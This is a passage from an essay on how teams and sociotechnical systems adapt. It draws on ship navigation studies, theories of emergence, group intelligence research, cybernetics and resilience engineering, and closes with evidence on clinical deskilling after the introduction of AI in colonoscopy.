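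Overlapping knowledge also takes time to teach, and Seifert and Hutchins knew of no way to quantify the trade-offs. They did not compare teams with different amounts of overlap. Their observations make it plausible that overlap helped the *Palau* team adapt, but do not show how much.

A crew may also lose such knowledge. *Compasses*, a chapter of a navigation manual, describes flux gate compasses, electronic instruments that correct for deviation and variation automatically. People who had only used one would not have to calculate these corrections themselves, and would have less reason to remember that deviation exists.

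### New equipment in operating rooms and on bridges

One incident on one ship can show that unplanned adaptation is possible, but not how common it is, and this team had several advantages. The triangle on the chart showed the members after every fix whether something was wrong. They could split the sum at any point and still get the right answer. They also belonged to a highly regulated organisation. In the Keller and Bazerman symposium, Bazerman notes that the improvised procedures quickly became a new set of regular ones, and that the setting left people little room to improvise. A less regulated group might have kept trying new orderings for much longer.

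Research on factories also suggests that the setting affects how well people adapt. Tyre and von Hippel (1997), in *The Situated Nature of Adaptive Learning in Organizations*, studied how people solved problems with new manufacturing equipment. They found that settings differed in the clues people could find about what was wrong, the ideas they encountered and the resources they could use. The same engineers may therefore adapt well on the factory floor and badly in a meeting room, or the reverse.

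A gyrocompass failure is sudden and obvious, but people more often have to adapt to equipment that works as its makers intended and does not suit the job. Richard Cook and David Woods studied this in hospitals in *Adapting to New Technology in the Operating Room* (1996). *Integration Work on the Ship's Bridge* (Lützhöft and Nyce, 2008) adopts its main concepts. "Clumsy automation" is technology that creates new mental and physical demands, which tend to come together when people are already busy. Users cope through "system tailoring", in which they change the equipment or its setup, and "task tailoring", in which they change how they work to fit what the equipment allows. Cook and Woods also warned that combining several devices into one may bring only small benefits, such as saving space or maintenance, while creating significant new work and risks for its users.

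Lützhöft and Nyce saw both kinds of tailoring at sea. Lützhöft, who had 13 years of sea experience, spent close to 300 hours on the bridges of 15 ships between 2000 and 2004, including small archipelago vessels, Baltic ferries and cargo ships. She and Nyce call what seafarers do to turn a collection of devices into a functioning workplace "integration work". One ship, built in the 1960s and later converted into a cruise liner, had navigation, control and communication equipment from 15 manufacturers.

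The clearest example of system tailoring involved an electronic chart that could record where someone had fallen overboard. Recording the position took an officer five steps, while also starting to turn the ship, calling the captain and crew, sounding alarms and launching a special lifebuoy. The crew printed the steps on strips of label tape and stuck them to the frame of the screen. Like the speed markers in a cockpit, the tape lets people see what they would otherwise have to remember. A test of the chart system by itself would miss the problem, because the function works well for someone with nothing else to do.

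Other adjustments were less visible. Some officers checked that two navigation devices held the same list of waypoints, the positions through which a ship plans to pass, by comparing the courses between the points. A list could contain a hundred points or more, and one device displayed a course as 000 while the other displayed it as 000.0. The officers did not consider the comparison much of an effort, and Lützhöft and Nyce say that seafarers generally take integration work for granted and seldom talk about it. This fits Hutchins's view that people can adapt without being able to describe what they are doing. A manager who asked the crew how they had adapted might therefore get a very incomplete answer.

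But these crews did much of their adapting deliberately; somebody had to decide to print the labels, for example. On one cargo ship with a very modern bridge, the officers chose not to give the system all the work they knew or suspected it could do. They preferred to navigate actively with satellite positions, radar and a paper chart, because they thought this gave them better control and made it easier to take over when necessary. The wider evidence therefore supports the claim that people adapt in the course of their work more strongly than the claim that they do so without reflection.

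Lützhöft and Nyce also disagree, at least in emphasis, with the idea that the system as a whole adapts. When the people and machines on a bridge do not fit together, the people usually change. As Lützhöft and Nyce put it, "The seafarer is the elastic, adaptive component". But what an adaptable person can do depends on the equipment, so adaptivity does not belong to people alone, and an employer needs to do more than hire adaptable people. On another cargo ship, officers had a faulty radar that they could not repair. Before switching it off, they worried about the rest of the navigation system, because they did not know which other parts would keep working. They were willing to adapt, but the way the devices were connected made the effects of their actions hard to predict.

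People's adjustments can also make matters worse later. Lützhöft and Nyce warn that a special way of setting up a device can turn into a ritual, which novices copy without learning what it is for. They think neither kind of tailoring works in the long run.

The grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* near Nantucket in 1995 shows how an informal rule can mislead a crew. Lützhöft and Dekker (2002), in *On Your Watch*, trace the events from the crew's point of view, because outsiders find it hard to understand why the officers did not cross-check their position. Lützhöft and Nyce's summary explains this partly by what the crew had learned about their equipment. They knew not to trust the chart on the radar screen when it jumped about, and they took this to mean that they could trust it when it stayed still. The first rule was sound, but the second does not follow from it, since a steady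 chart can still be in the wrong place. On the *Palau*, an oversized triangle repeatedly showed the plotter that something was wrong, whereas the *Royal Majesty*'s officers took a steady picture as a sign that everything was right.

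## Is adaptivity really irreducible to the parts?

Hutchins explained how the *Palau*'s team coped by describing particular people, instruments and habits. For William Wimsatt, a philosopher of biology, a property like adaptivity can be explained this way and still belong to the whole. In *Aggregativity*, Wimsatt (1997) observes that most philosophers define emergence in a way that rules out a reductive explanation, one in terms of the parts and their interactions. Most scientists, however, call a property emergent if it depends on how the parts are organised, even when they can explain exactly how.

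Wimsatt sides with the scientists. *Aggregate, composed, and evolved systems* (2006) gives the example of an electronic oscillator, which an engineer can make by connecting a coil, a capacitor and a resistor to a voltage source in the right way. None of these parts does anything like oscillating by itself. The oscillation is emergent, yet a simple theory gives its frequency from the properties of the parts.

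### Four conditions for a mere sum

Wimsatt works backwards. He asks when a property of a system is nothing more than the sum of what its parts contribute, and he counts every shortfall as a kind of emergence. Such a property has to meet four conditions:

1. It stays the same when someone rearranges the parts or swaps them for others of the relevant kind.
2. Adding or removing parts changes only its amount.
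3. It stays the same when someone takes the system apart and puts the parts together in different groupings.
4. The parts do not help or hinder one another in producing it.

Mass meets all four. Volume does not, because salt and water take up less room together than they did apart.

The sum that gives a true bearing comes close to being a simple aggregate of its parts. A navigator can add the compass heading, deviation, variation and relative bearing in any order or grouping and get the same answer. But the deviation depends on the heading, so changing the heading also changes the deviation. Wimsatt thinks most apparent aggregates are like this, and that they look simple because people have overlooked something they were holding constant.

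The team's ability to cope without its gyrocompass is much less like a sum of its parts, partly because it depends on who does which job. If the two bearing takers changed sides, it would probably make little difference. But if the plotter changed places with a novice bearing taker, the team would have the same people and tools, while the person looking at the oversized triangle might never have heard of deviation.

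Removing a part can eliminate an ability rather than reduce it proportionally. A team that goes from three bearings to two loses all of its ability to notice a bad bearing, because two lines cross at a point whether or not the bearings are right.

Regrouping also reduces the number of additions the team needs, because one person can work out the heading for all three bearings. An examiner who timed people on complete bearings and added up the times would therefore overestimate the team's work.

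Members help one another by catching mistakes, and extra arithmetic hinders this by using up the attention it requires. How many of one person's errors go uncorrected therefore depends partly on how busy the others are.

So adaptivity fails all four conditions, and the weak form of the thesis is true. That shows little, because the stability of a pile of rocks also fails most of them, and mass is the only real property in Wimsatt's table of examples that passes without qualification. He says the ways a property fails are much more interesting than the label "emergent".

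How far a team falls short of the conditions also doesn't measure how adaptive it is. The Navy's promotion system gives experienced sailors knowledge of several jobs, which makes them easier to swap. If everyone on a team could do every job, the team would come closer to meeting the swapping condition, and it would probably adapt better for the same reason.

### When separate tests mislead

The middle form is the claim that isolated tests of the parts do not predict how the system will adapt. Another of Wimsatt's examples, a chain of amplifiers, helps show when this is likely. If each amplifier multiplies every signal by a fixed amount, an engineer can test them one at a time and multiply the results, and their order makes no difference. Real amplifiers behave this way only within limits, because none has unlimited power.

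Suppose amplifier A multiplies a signal by ten but can't put out more than 1 volt, and amplifier B doubles a signal. When they are connected in series, a signal of 0.01 volts comes out at 0.2 volts in either order, as someone who had tested each amplifier separately would predict. For a signal of 0.2 volts, the same person would predict 4 volts. But with A first, A reaches its limit of 1 volt and B doubles that to 2 volts. With B first, A limits the output to 1 volt. Someone who had tested the amplifiers only with faint signals wouldn't know that the order mattered.

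Trist and colleagues compared two similar coal-mining panels that were organised differently, and the difference hardly mattered until the seam got worse. Tests under ordinary conditions can make a system look more like the sum of its parts than it is.

An engineer who had also tested A with strong signals and had the wiring diagram could have predicted all of these outputs. The biologist Richard Levins, whose classification Wimsatt develops, called this kind of system a "composed system". Its parts can be fully understood in isolation because they pass a signal along without changing how the other parts respond. In an "evolved system", the parts have developed together, and it may be hard even to identify them.

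A composed system's adaptivity, *A*, depends on its components' test results, the *c*'s, and on the relations among the components, *R*, but the *c*'s don't change with *R*. In an evolved system, each *c* is itself partly a result of *R*. A navigation team is partly composed and partly evolved, since a protractor works the same way whoever holds it, but a sailor's skill depends on who has been correcting his mistakes. Even if the tests were excellent, the people's scores will go out of date as they work together. This is a better argument for the middle form than the general observation that relations matter.

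### What strong emergence would take

Here, a property is weakly emergent if it depends on organisation but a complete account of the parts and their relations would explain it. It is strongly emergent if even that account would leave it unexplained. Miller (2024) notes, however, that Jessica Wilson uses "weak emergence" for non-reductive physicalism, the view that everything is physical but higher levels still need their own explanations. That is already a stronger requirement than Wimsatt's.

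Nothing in Hutchins's account of navigation points to strong emergence. Like the explanation of the oscillator, his explanation of how the team fixes the ship's position describes the parts, what each does and how they are connected, and this leaves nothing further to explain.

Hutchins's account of the plotter's discovery has a gap because the last step took place out of sight, but a gap in a video recording is not evidence that no explanation exists. Supporting the strong form would require something like two teams that matched in their members' knowledge and habits, tools, arrangements and surroundings, yet adapted in systematically different ways. None of the field studies provides anything close to that comparison.

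An explanation confined to the system may also fail, as Wimsatt points out, because the property depends on things outside it. A wider explanation may then succeed. A researcher who studied only the people on the bridge might be puzzled by how well they knew one another's jobs, which the Navy's promotion system explains. This kind of failure is a reason to redraw the system's boundary rather than give up on explaining the property.

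### Where interactions are weak

Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) gives the best reason for thinking that separate tests will often be good enough. Simon argued that many complex systems are "nearly decomposable", meaning that interactions are strong within subsystems and weak between them. Each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run depends only on their overall state.

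Simon's illustration was a building with thick walls between rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a temperature difference between two cubicles in the same room halves every seven minutes, while a difference between two rooms halves every twelve hours. After an hour, less than 1 per cent of the difference between the cubicles remains, compared with about 94 per cent of the difference between the rooms. Someone forecasting a room's temperatures over the next hour can more or less ignore the room next door. To forecast the next two days, they need the other room's average temperature, but not the temperature of each cubicle in it.

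Much of a navigation team's routine work seems to be nearly decomposable. During one three-minute cycle, how accurately a sailor reads a bearing has little to do with how neatly the plotter draws, so the Navy could learn something useful by testing bearing takers apart from the team. The same is true of many components of many systems, which limits the middle form of the claim a good deal. The claim is least plausible for brief, routine work in which people seldom need anything from each other.

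But a system is nearly decomposable under certain conditions, and a disturbance can change those conditions. Once the *Palau*'s gyrocompass had failed, the person doing the calculations had to wait for the heading, and a turn of the ship between two sightings could spoil the result. Jobs that had been almost separate now depended on each other from minute to minute. The middle form is therefore most plausible for the situations that call for adaptation, though how plausible depends on how much the disturbance makes the jobs depend on each other. A failure that an engineer can fix with a spare part may not have this effect at all.

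A part can send little information to the rest of a system and still affect it strongly. The philosopher John Haugeland, in an argument that Blomberg traces back to Simon, divides systems according to how much information flows between their parts. A component is a cluster with a lot of information flowing inside it and a narrow, well-defined connection to everything else. By this standard, the bearing takers are separate from the people on the bridge, since they report little more than a landmark and three digits by telephone. Yet if one of those digits is wrong, the line on the chart may be wrong by a hundred degrees. To decide whether a part can be studied alone, a tester should ask how much the rest of the system changes when the part's output changes, as well as how much information the part transmits.

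### Is it the team that thinks?

Philosophers have mostly argued about whether a team and its tools can think, which is a different question. Blomberg separates four claims that proponents of distributed cognition tend to make together: fieldwork can improve our idea of what minds do; sociotechnical systems compute, and cognitive science should study them; a person's thinking can extend into the surroundings; and a sociotechnical system can be an agent with its own memory and perceptions. A person could accept any of the first three without accepting the last, and none of the four is the claim about adaptivity.

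According to Blomberg, Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa regard distributed cognition as a theory of "naturally occurring computation" rather than of cognition, because they think the processes that have the distinguishing mark of cognition in fact all happen in brains. They also argue that something can be connected to a thought process without being part of it. A pilot's thinking responds to the speed card, for example, but that doesn't show that the card is part of that thinking. And if anything that contributes to intelligent behaviour counted as cognition, many chemical processes in the brain would count too, and the term would no longer be useful.

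Robert Rupert objects on grounds of economy. He proposes that thinking happens inside individuals but depends very heavily and in unexpected ways on tools and surroundings. He believes this "embedded" view accounts for the evidence at least as well as the view that thinking extends beyond the head. He argues that the representations groups pass around, such as numbers in a log, are conventional signs that prompt thoughts in people, and that a group could count as a thinker only if these signs were mental representations in their own right. Rupert's survey *Empirical Arguments for Group Minds* (2011) also considers an argument from effects that no individual intended, which is close to what Hutchins says about the *Palau*, and counters it with Occam's razor. The survey concludes that much depends on what makes something cognitive, and leaves that question open.

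Even if Rupert is right, adaptivity is no easier to predict. If a pilot's thinking depends on the cockpit in unexpected ways, an examiner would misjudge that pilot by testing them in an empty room. Adams and Aizawa's position doesn't undermine the claim about adaptivity either, since a system that only computes can still change how it computes.

In *Recognizing group cognition*, Theiner, Allen and Goldstone (2010) try to avoid searching for a mark of the cognitive by looking at particular abilities, such as solving problems and remembering. They argue that groups have abilities that depend on their organisation and exceed the sum of their members' abilities, so group cognition is emergent in Wimsatt's sense. They add that anyone who denies in advance that cognition can occur at more than one level must explain why it is confined to one.

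Ludwig's *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?* describes an experiment on group adaptation in which 106 people were divided into 18 groups connected over the internet. In each game, a computer chose a number between 51 and 100, and every member entered a number between 0 and 50. The computer added up the entries and told the group either how far the total was from the target or only whether it was too high or too low. Then the group tried again. The groups got better with practice, partly because their members drifted into different roles, with some changing their numbers a lot after feedback and others mostly leaving theirs alone.

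A short calculation, which is mine to borrow from arithmetic rather than from the experiment, shows why the roles help.

 Suppose the total is off by an amount *E*, and each member *i* corrects for a share *r*ᵢ of it. The error in the next round is then

(1 − Σ*r*ᵢ) × *E*.

Someone playing alone should correct for the whole error, so that *r* = 1 and the next error is zero. If four people in a group each do this, the error is multiplied by 1 − 4 = −3, so a total that was 12 too low becomes 36 too high. If one of them makes the whole correction and the other three change nothing, the group is right on the next try. Four players with perfect solo scores could therefore do badly as a team until they learned to react differently. The middle form holds here, but the strong form fails because anyone who knows the four strategies and the rule for adding them can work out what will happen.

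Ludwig does not think that any of this reveals a group mind. He objects to an inference: a group did something, an individual who did it would need a certain mental property, and so the group has that property. The same reasoning would turn several people lifting a piano into an extra lifter. On his analysis, "we lifted the piano" means

(∃*e*)(each *x* of us)(*x* is an agent of *e*, and *e* is a lifting of the piano).

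In words, there was one event and each of us was an agent of it. The sentence doesn't require a further agent called "we", and Ludwig says the same of "we solved the problem". In *Anthropocentric Bias in Theories of Group Cognition*, Theiner replies to critics in general that they wrongly expect groups to have minds in the same sense as human beings. Ludwig has the stronger argument about ordinary language, but his analysis is compatible with everything the experiment found about how groups improve.

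Button complained that the cognitive vocabulary adds nothing to Hutchins's description of the work. Sociologists had for decades been explaining how people coordinate their actions, and he asked what they would gain from a computational model of it. One reply is that tracing representational states led Hutchins to things that a plainer description could miss, such as the extra chances to catch an error under the new altitude rule. But Hutchins could have found these by tracing "information" instead, so Button's objection to the word "cognition" mostly holds. The objection gives no reason to doubt that the rule changed what the crew could do.

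Bonnie Nardi, who studies how people use technology, raised an objection that does affect the claim about adaptivity. She argued that distributed cognition treats people and tools as equivalent parts of a system, although only people are conscious and have aims. A speed card cannot notice that it is open at the wrong page. A defender can reply that describing people and cards in the same terms is a way of following information and doesn't imply that they are alike in other respects. That is a fair reply, but a study of adaptation also has to explain why people changed what they were doing, which requires identifying the parts of the system that have purposes.

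Blomberg also says, following Victor Kaptelinin and Nardi, that distributed cognition seems best suited to highly structured systems with an overall goal. Everyone on a ship's bridge wants to avoid running aground. In a hospital, managers may want shorter waiting times while nurses want fewer mistakes, and a change that serves one purpose may harm the other. Since a system is adaptive only with respect to a purpose, researchers have to say whose purpose they mean before they can measure whether the system adapted.

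### A test of groups' general ability

Field studies rarely include separate tests of the members, so they can't show how badly such tests would have predicted the result. Psychologists have come closer in the laboratory. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, borrowed their method from research on individuals. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and factor analysis, a statistical technique that looks for a few underlying quantities behind many scores, yields a single main factor known as general intelligence. Woolley and colleagues asked whether groups have a similar factor, which they called *c*, for collective intelligence. (It has nothing to do with the *c*'s above.)

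In their first study, 40 groups of three worked together for up to five hours. The researchers measured each person's intelligence and gave the groups tasks such as brainstorming, solving visual puzzles and planning a shopping trip. At the end, each group played draughts against a computer. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, with an average correlation of 0.28, and the main factor accounted for 43 per cent of the variance. A group's *c* correlated at 0.52 with its result at draughts. The average intelligence of its members correlated at only 0.18 with that result, and the intelligence of its most intelligent member at 0.13, neither of which was statistically significant.

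The second study had 152 groups of two to five people and ended with an architectural design task. When 63 people did this task alone, their intelligence predicted how well they did, with a correlation of 0.33. In groups, the correlation with average intelligence fell to 0.18. Across both studies, the members' average intelligence had a correlation of only 0.15 with *c*, and so accounted for about 2 per cent of its variance. Groups had a higher *c* if their members were better at reading emotions from photographs of eyes (0.26), and a lower one if a few people did most of the talking (−0.41 for the variance in speaking turns).

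The figure of 43 per cent sounds more impressive than it is. If *k* tasks all have the same correlation *ρ* with one another, the main factor accounts for a share of

(1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)/*k*

of the variance. With five tasks that have nothing in common, this is already 20 per cent. With a correlation of 0.28 it is 42 per cent, so the large number is mostly the modest correlation over again.

The weak results for members' intelligence also call for caution. With 40 groups, a correlation has to reach about 0.31 to be significant, so the first study could easily have missed a real but moderate effect. The researchers also assigned people to groups at random, which makes the groups' averages similar, because the average score of four randomly chosen people varies only half as much as one person's score. In a company whose teams range from mostly specialists to mostly beginners, members' ability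 might predict a great deal about team performance.

Crede and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, re-examined data from six published samples and found generally weak support for the general factor, *c*. It explained little of the variance on many of the tasks. In the first study by Woolley and colleagues, *c* had a correlation of 0.86 with the visual puzzles but only 0.38 with brainstorming, where it explained about 14 per cent of the variance. Crede and Howardson also suspected that two features of the data had inflated the correlations between tasks. Some groups seemed not to have tried very hard, which would lower their scores on every task. The data were also nested, meaning that they came in clusters with shared influences, which can make unrelated tasks appear correlated.

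This is a serious criticism of *c*, but not of the idea that a group's performance depends on more than its members. The World Economic Forum's *We've just uncovered a surprising fact about teamwork* (2017) reports Credé's own view that groups are too complex for one general factor and that leadership, communication and decision-making skills all matter. LSE's *Collective intelligence is not necessarily present in virtual groups* also casts doubt on a single factor, but still concludes that performance depends more on the task and on how a group communicates than on its members' intelligence.

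Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups*, then pooled 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. They found strong support for a general factor, which predicted performance on tasks not used to calculate it. The best predictor of the factor was how the group collaborated, followed by the members' skill and the group's composition. But collaboration has to be measured by watching the group at work, so this measure unsurprisingly predicts the group's results better than a test its members took beforehand. That advantage is a point in favour of testing whole systems.

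The pooled result did not settle the matter. *g versus c*, another meta-analysis from 2021, covered 1,359 groups in 19 samples, only seven of which came from researchers independent of Woolley and her co-authors. Every independent attempt to reproduce the factor failed at least partly, while every attempt by Woolley's collaborators succeeded. The pattern is worrying, though differences in tasks and methods might explain it. In *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025) analysed data from 22 studies with the same totals and favoured a hierarchy with three factors, for memory, attention and reasoning.

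Researchers also disagree about how much members' individual intelligence matters. Earlier meta-analyses found an average correlation of 0.28 between members' average intelligence and group performance, which is higher than Woolley and colleagues found but still leaves more than 90 per cent of the variance unexplained. *High-performing teams*, however, cites studies by Bates and Gupta in which members' average IQ accounted for around 80 per cent of the differences between groups. If that figure held generally, the middle form would be wrong for tasks of this kind, and an employer could pick a good team by testing people individually. On balance the evidence is against it, but the estimates vary too widely to assume that one answer fits every sort of work.

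The researchers set the tasks for all these groups and never disabled their equipment partway through. A comparison of 21 experiments found a general factor across well-structured tasks but not across ill-structured ones, and finding out why every position on the chart is wrong is a very ill-structured task. A group's score on puzzles and brainstorming may therefore be a poor guide to how it would adapt, even though the score comes from a test of the whole group.

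## What gives a system room to adapt, and does AI add to it or reduce it?

The *Palau*'s navigators coped with the loss of their gyrocompass partly because they had a backup magnetic compass and knew one another's jobs. Several theories try to explain more generally what gives a system room to adapt. The oldest precise one comes from W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist who helped found cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

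### Enough responses for the disturbances

Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, treats control as a game played on a table of outcomes. The disturbance determines the row. The controller, knowing the row, chooses a column as its response, and the outcome is the cell where the two meet. Ashby assumes that no outcome appears twice in the same column, so the same response to two different disturbances always gives different outcomes.

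Suppose there are nine possible disturbances and three possible responses. Each response produces the desired outcome against one disturbance at most, so the controller can succeed against no more than three of the nine. A controller that only wants the outcomes to vary as little as possible can reduce nine different outcomes to three, but no further. In general, with *r* disturbances and *c* responses, there will be at least *r*/*c* different outcomes. If *V* stands for the logarithm of the number of possibilities, this becomes

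*V*(outcomes) ≥ *V*(disturbances) − *V*(responses).

Ashby called this the law of requisite variety. His example is a press photographer whose twenty subjects all differ in distance and lighting. The camera needs at least twenty settings to make every negative equally sharp and dense. A cleverer device can't avoid this requirement, because the law follows from counting the cells of a table.

Heylighen and Joslyn, in *The Law of Requisite Variety*, object that a bacterium copes with a complex environment using only two actions, increasing or decreasing its random movements. But Ashby also gave a more general version of the law. If each response has the same result against *k* different disturbances, the minimum number of outcomes for *r* disturbances and *c* responses falls to *r*/(*kc*). With *k* = 3, three responses can be enough for nine disturbances. A tortoise's shell, for example, makes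 many different bites and blows equally harmless. A navigation team therefore needs fewer responses in a wide bay than in a narrow channel, because more errors are harmless there.

Responses are also useless to a controller that can't tell which disturbance it faces. Ashby showed that a controller can't remove more variety than it can receive and pass on as information. A fencer who knows a hundred parries gains little from them if he can't see the attack. Ashby applied the limit to politics, arguing that Hitler, as a regulator, had only one man's capacity, even though his control over Germany was commonly described as total. Ashby left this claim for others to test, but it suggests one reason for spreading control over many people.

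Ashby's law assumes that somebody could write out the table of disturbances and responses. On the *Palau*, the team arrived at a division of labour that nobody had listed as a response. The law sets a minimum for the number of responses but doesn't explain where new ones come from.

### Spare parts and spare skills

Fred Emery, a psychologist who worked with Trist at the Tavistock Institute, distinguished two sources of spare capacity. With "redundancy of parts", each person does one narrow job and someone else is available as a replacement. With "redundancy of functions", each person can do several jobs but uses only some of their skills at a time. The first arrangement needs a supervisor to decide when to replace someone, whereas people with several skills can rearrange the work themselves. The conventional and composite teams in the coal mines differed in much this way.

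A calculation with invented numbers shows how much versatility can be worth. Four jobs need doing every day, and each worker is absent on 10 per cent of days, independently of the others. An employer who hires eight specialists, two for each job, has all four jobs covered with probability

(1 − 0.1²)⁴ ≈ 0.96.

If the employer instead hires six people who can each do any of the jobs, any four of them are enough, and the probability rises to about 0.98 even with two fewer people. But the employer has to pay for the extra training, and the comparison assumes that a generalist does each job as well as a specialist.

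Spares help much less if the same cause can disable all of them. In June 1982, a British Airways Boeing 747 flew into volcanic ash above the Indian Ocean and lost all four engines within minutes. The plane could have kept flying with one engine out, but the ash affected every engine in the same way. The crew glided out of the cloud and restarted the engines.

Emery's distinction works best for a single workplace. Selsky, Ramírez and Babüroğlu (2012), in *Collaborative Capability Design*, propose a third principle, "redundancy of potentialities", and apply it to work that spans several organisations, where no single employer can train everyone or move them around.

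### How a system runs out of room

David Woods's theory of graceful extensibility is about what happens when a system runs out of spare capacity. *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (Woods, 2018) starts from the fact that every system has finite resources and will meet events outside the range it can handle. A system's "capacity for maneuver" is what it has left to meet the next demand. The system is saturated when current demands have used up that capacity, and brittle if its performance then collapses. Graceful extensibility is the ability to stretch beyond the usual limit by finding new resources, relationships and priorities, as an emergency department does after a disaster with many casualties.

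The simplest mathematical model of a queue, which is not part of Woods's theory, shows why trouble can arrive so suddenly. Patients call a nurse at random times, and each call takes ten minutes on average. If the nurse is busy for a fraction *u* of the time, the average wait is

10 × *u*/(1 − *u*) minutes.

The wait is 10 minutes when the nurse is busy half the time, 90 minutes at 90 per cent and 190 minutes at 95 per cent. Raising the nurse's busy time from 90 to 95 per cent adds more waiting than raising it from zero to 90. A manager who sees the nurse's idle time as waste could remove most of the ward's room to adapt for a small gain in efficiency. Woods warns that organisations under pressure to produce often do this without realising it.

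No unit can have enough capacity for every surprise, so much depends on whether neighbouring units lend it capacity or use up what it has. Woods describes three ways this arrangement can break down. A system may respond too slowly as problems multiply, until it has no capacity left. Its units may work at cross-purposes. Or its members may keep using an approach that no longer works and explain away the evidence against it.

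*Graceful extensibility in asset management* (Moerman, Schraagen and colleagues, 2021) compares the theory with the history of the Fyra V250, a high-speed train between Amsterdam and Brussels. It entered service on 9 December 2012, five years late. On 17 January 2013, the operators withdrew every train because one had lost a base plate to ice and others kept having faults. The existing service had already ended, and the operators had prepared no alternative.

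The Dutch and Belgian operators tried to pass the risk to the manufacturer with a turnkey contract, which made it responsible for both design and construction. The contract also limited the operators' chances to watch the work and notice problems early. Later, the manufacturer did not share everything it knew about defects. The contract protected the operators from some of the risk on paper, but it made it harder for the organisations to help one another.

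Moerman and colleagues found most of the patterns in Woods's theory, though they saw no sign that the organisations thought in terms of capacity for maneuver. But they chose the train as an example of failure and had 430 coded items from reports, memos and videos to search, so they were very likely to find overoptimism and poor coordination. Predicting which of several new trains would fail would be a much harder test of the theory.

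### Arrangements that nobody assigned

Woods explains when units need help better than he explains how people rearrange themselves to provide it. Naikar and colleagues (2023), in *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings*, call this rearrangement self-organisation. In their account, ranks and procedures limit people to actions that suit familiar conditions. When conditions change, people work within broader limits, such as the purpose of the work and the resources available, and do what the situation seems to require. Each person's actions change what the others can do. If an arrangement emerges that fits the new conditions, it becomes stable and starts to guide what they do next.

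Naikar and colleagues draw on several field studies. On US Navy aircraft carriers, researchers saw a rigid hierarchy give way to flat, informal groups that nobody had planned, in which people kept changing roles. In a study of firefighters, most interviewees reported breaking standard procedures to serve the organisation's wider goals.

Designers of automation usually imagine one person and one machine and decide in advance which will do what. Naikar and colleagues expect this approach to produce brittle systems. They would rather give people and AI overlapping abilities so that work can move between them. This extends Emery's redundancy of functions to include machines.

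They illustrate this with an imaginary ambulance service. A machine finds the fastest route to an emergency. A dispatcher overhears a colleague mention a blocked road and suggests a detour, but when the driver reaches the blockage, he or she sees a way round through a golf course. Once the ambulance is on the grass, the machine calculates a new route. The final route depends on all of them, and no one could have assigned the decision to cross the golf course to anybody beforehand.

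The example is only plausible, but a study of military transport by Roth and colleagues, cited by Naikar and colleagues, offers some evidence. The schedules that a machine proposed were usually out of date, because circumstances such as the commander's priorities had changed. When people could adjust the machine's settings and add their own options, they considered a wider range of solutions than they might have found alone. In Ashby's terms, a machine that offers only "accept" and "reject" leaves its user with two responses. *Comparing Socio-technical Design Principles with Guidelines for Human-centered AI* (Herrmann, 2024) recommends that people be able to interrupt an AI process and control part of it closely without shutting down the rest.

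### When sensible adjustments add up to danger

People who rearrange their own work may make it more dangerous. In 1997, Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer and safety researcher, described work as taking place inside three boundaries, where crossing one leads to bankruptcy, another to more work than staff can do, and the third to accidents. Managers cut costs to avoid bankruptcy, and staff look for easier methods to reduce their workload. Both pressures tend to push everyday practice towards the accident boundary. People can't easily see that boundary, because backup protections usually prevent a single violation from having any visible effect.

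Experience can even make the drift seem safe. Suppose a shortcut saves ten minutes a shift but raises the chance of a serious accident from 1 in 100,000 shifts to 1 in 10,000. A team that takes the shortcut on all 250 of its shifts in a year still has a 97.5 per cent chance of avoiding one. From the team's point of view, it has adapted well. An organisation with 400 such teams should expect about ten serious accidents a year instead of one.

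One of Rasmussen's examples was the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 after leaving harbour with its bow doors open, killing 193 people. Those responsible for the ship's design, cargo and timetable, and for the harbour, had each made decisions that suited their own part of the operation, and none of them could easily see how the decisions would combine.

Woods describes units that work at cross-purposes as "locally adaptive, but globally maladaptive", and cites a study of hospitals in which departments protected their own capacity at others' expense. For example, a ward that is almost full can delay new admissions. Those patients then wait in the emergency department, which leaves less room there for new arrivals. Testing the ward alone would show a successful adaptation but miss the effect on the emergency department.

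Rasmussen's model is more useful for explaining accidents than for predicting them, since nobody knows exactly where the safety boundary is until someone crosses it. But it shows why giving every unit more freedom to adapt may not make the whole system more adaptive, because someone also has to be able to see the combined effect of the units' adjustments.

### Do people lose the skills they hand over?

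AI can add to a system's responses, but it may also reduce what people can do without it. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera. One aim is to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Computer-aided detection marks suspicious areas on the screen during the examination.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres that had introduced such a system. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent) before and in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent) after, a difference of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

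This would be a serious loss, but the study can't show that AI caused it. Colonoscopies weren't randomly assigned to the two periods, so the patients may have differed, or detection may have been changing for another reason. Three months is also a short time in which to lose a skill. The researchers adjusted for some differences and still found lower odds of detection after AI was introduced (odds ratio 0.69), but they could not rule out other explanations.

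Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they had it and after it was removed. The researchers counted the examinations in which a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
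|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

None of the changes among the experienced doctors was statistically significant. The inexperienced doctors found significantly more polyps with AI. After the AI was removed, their detection rate did not differ significantly from their starting rate, with an odds ratio of 1.03 after adjusting for differences between the doctors. Pedersen and colleagues had expected the improvement to last, but it seems to have depended mostly on the doctor and the machine working together.

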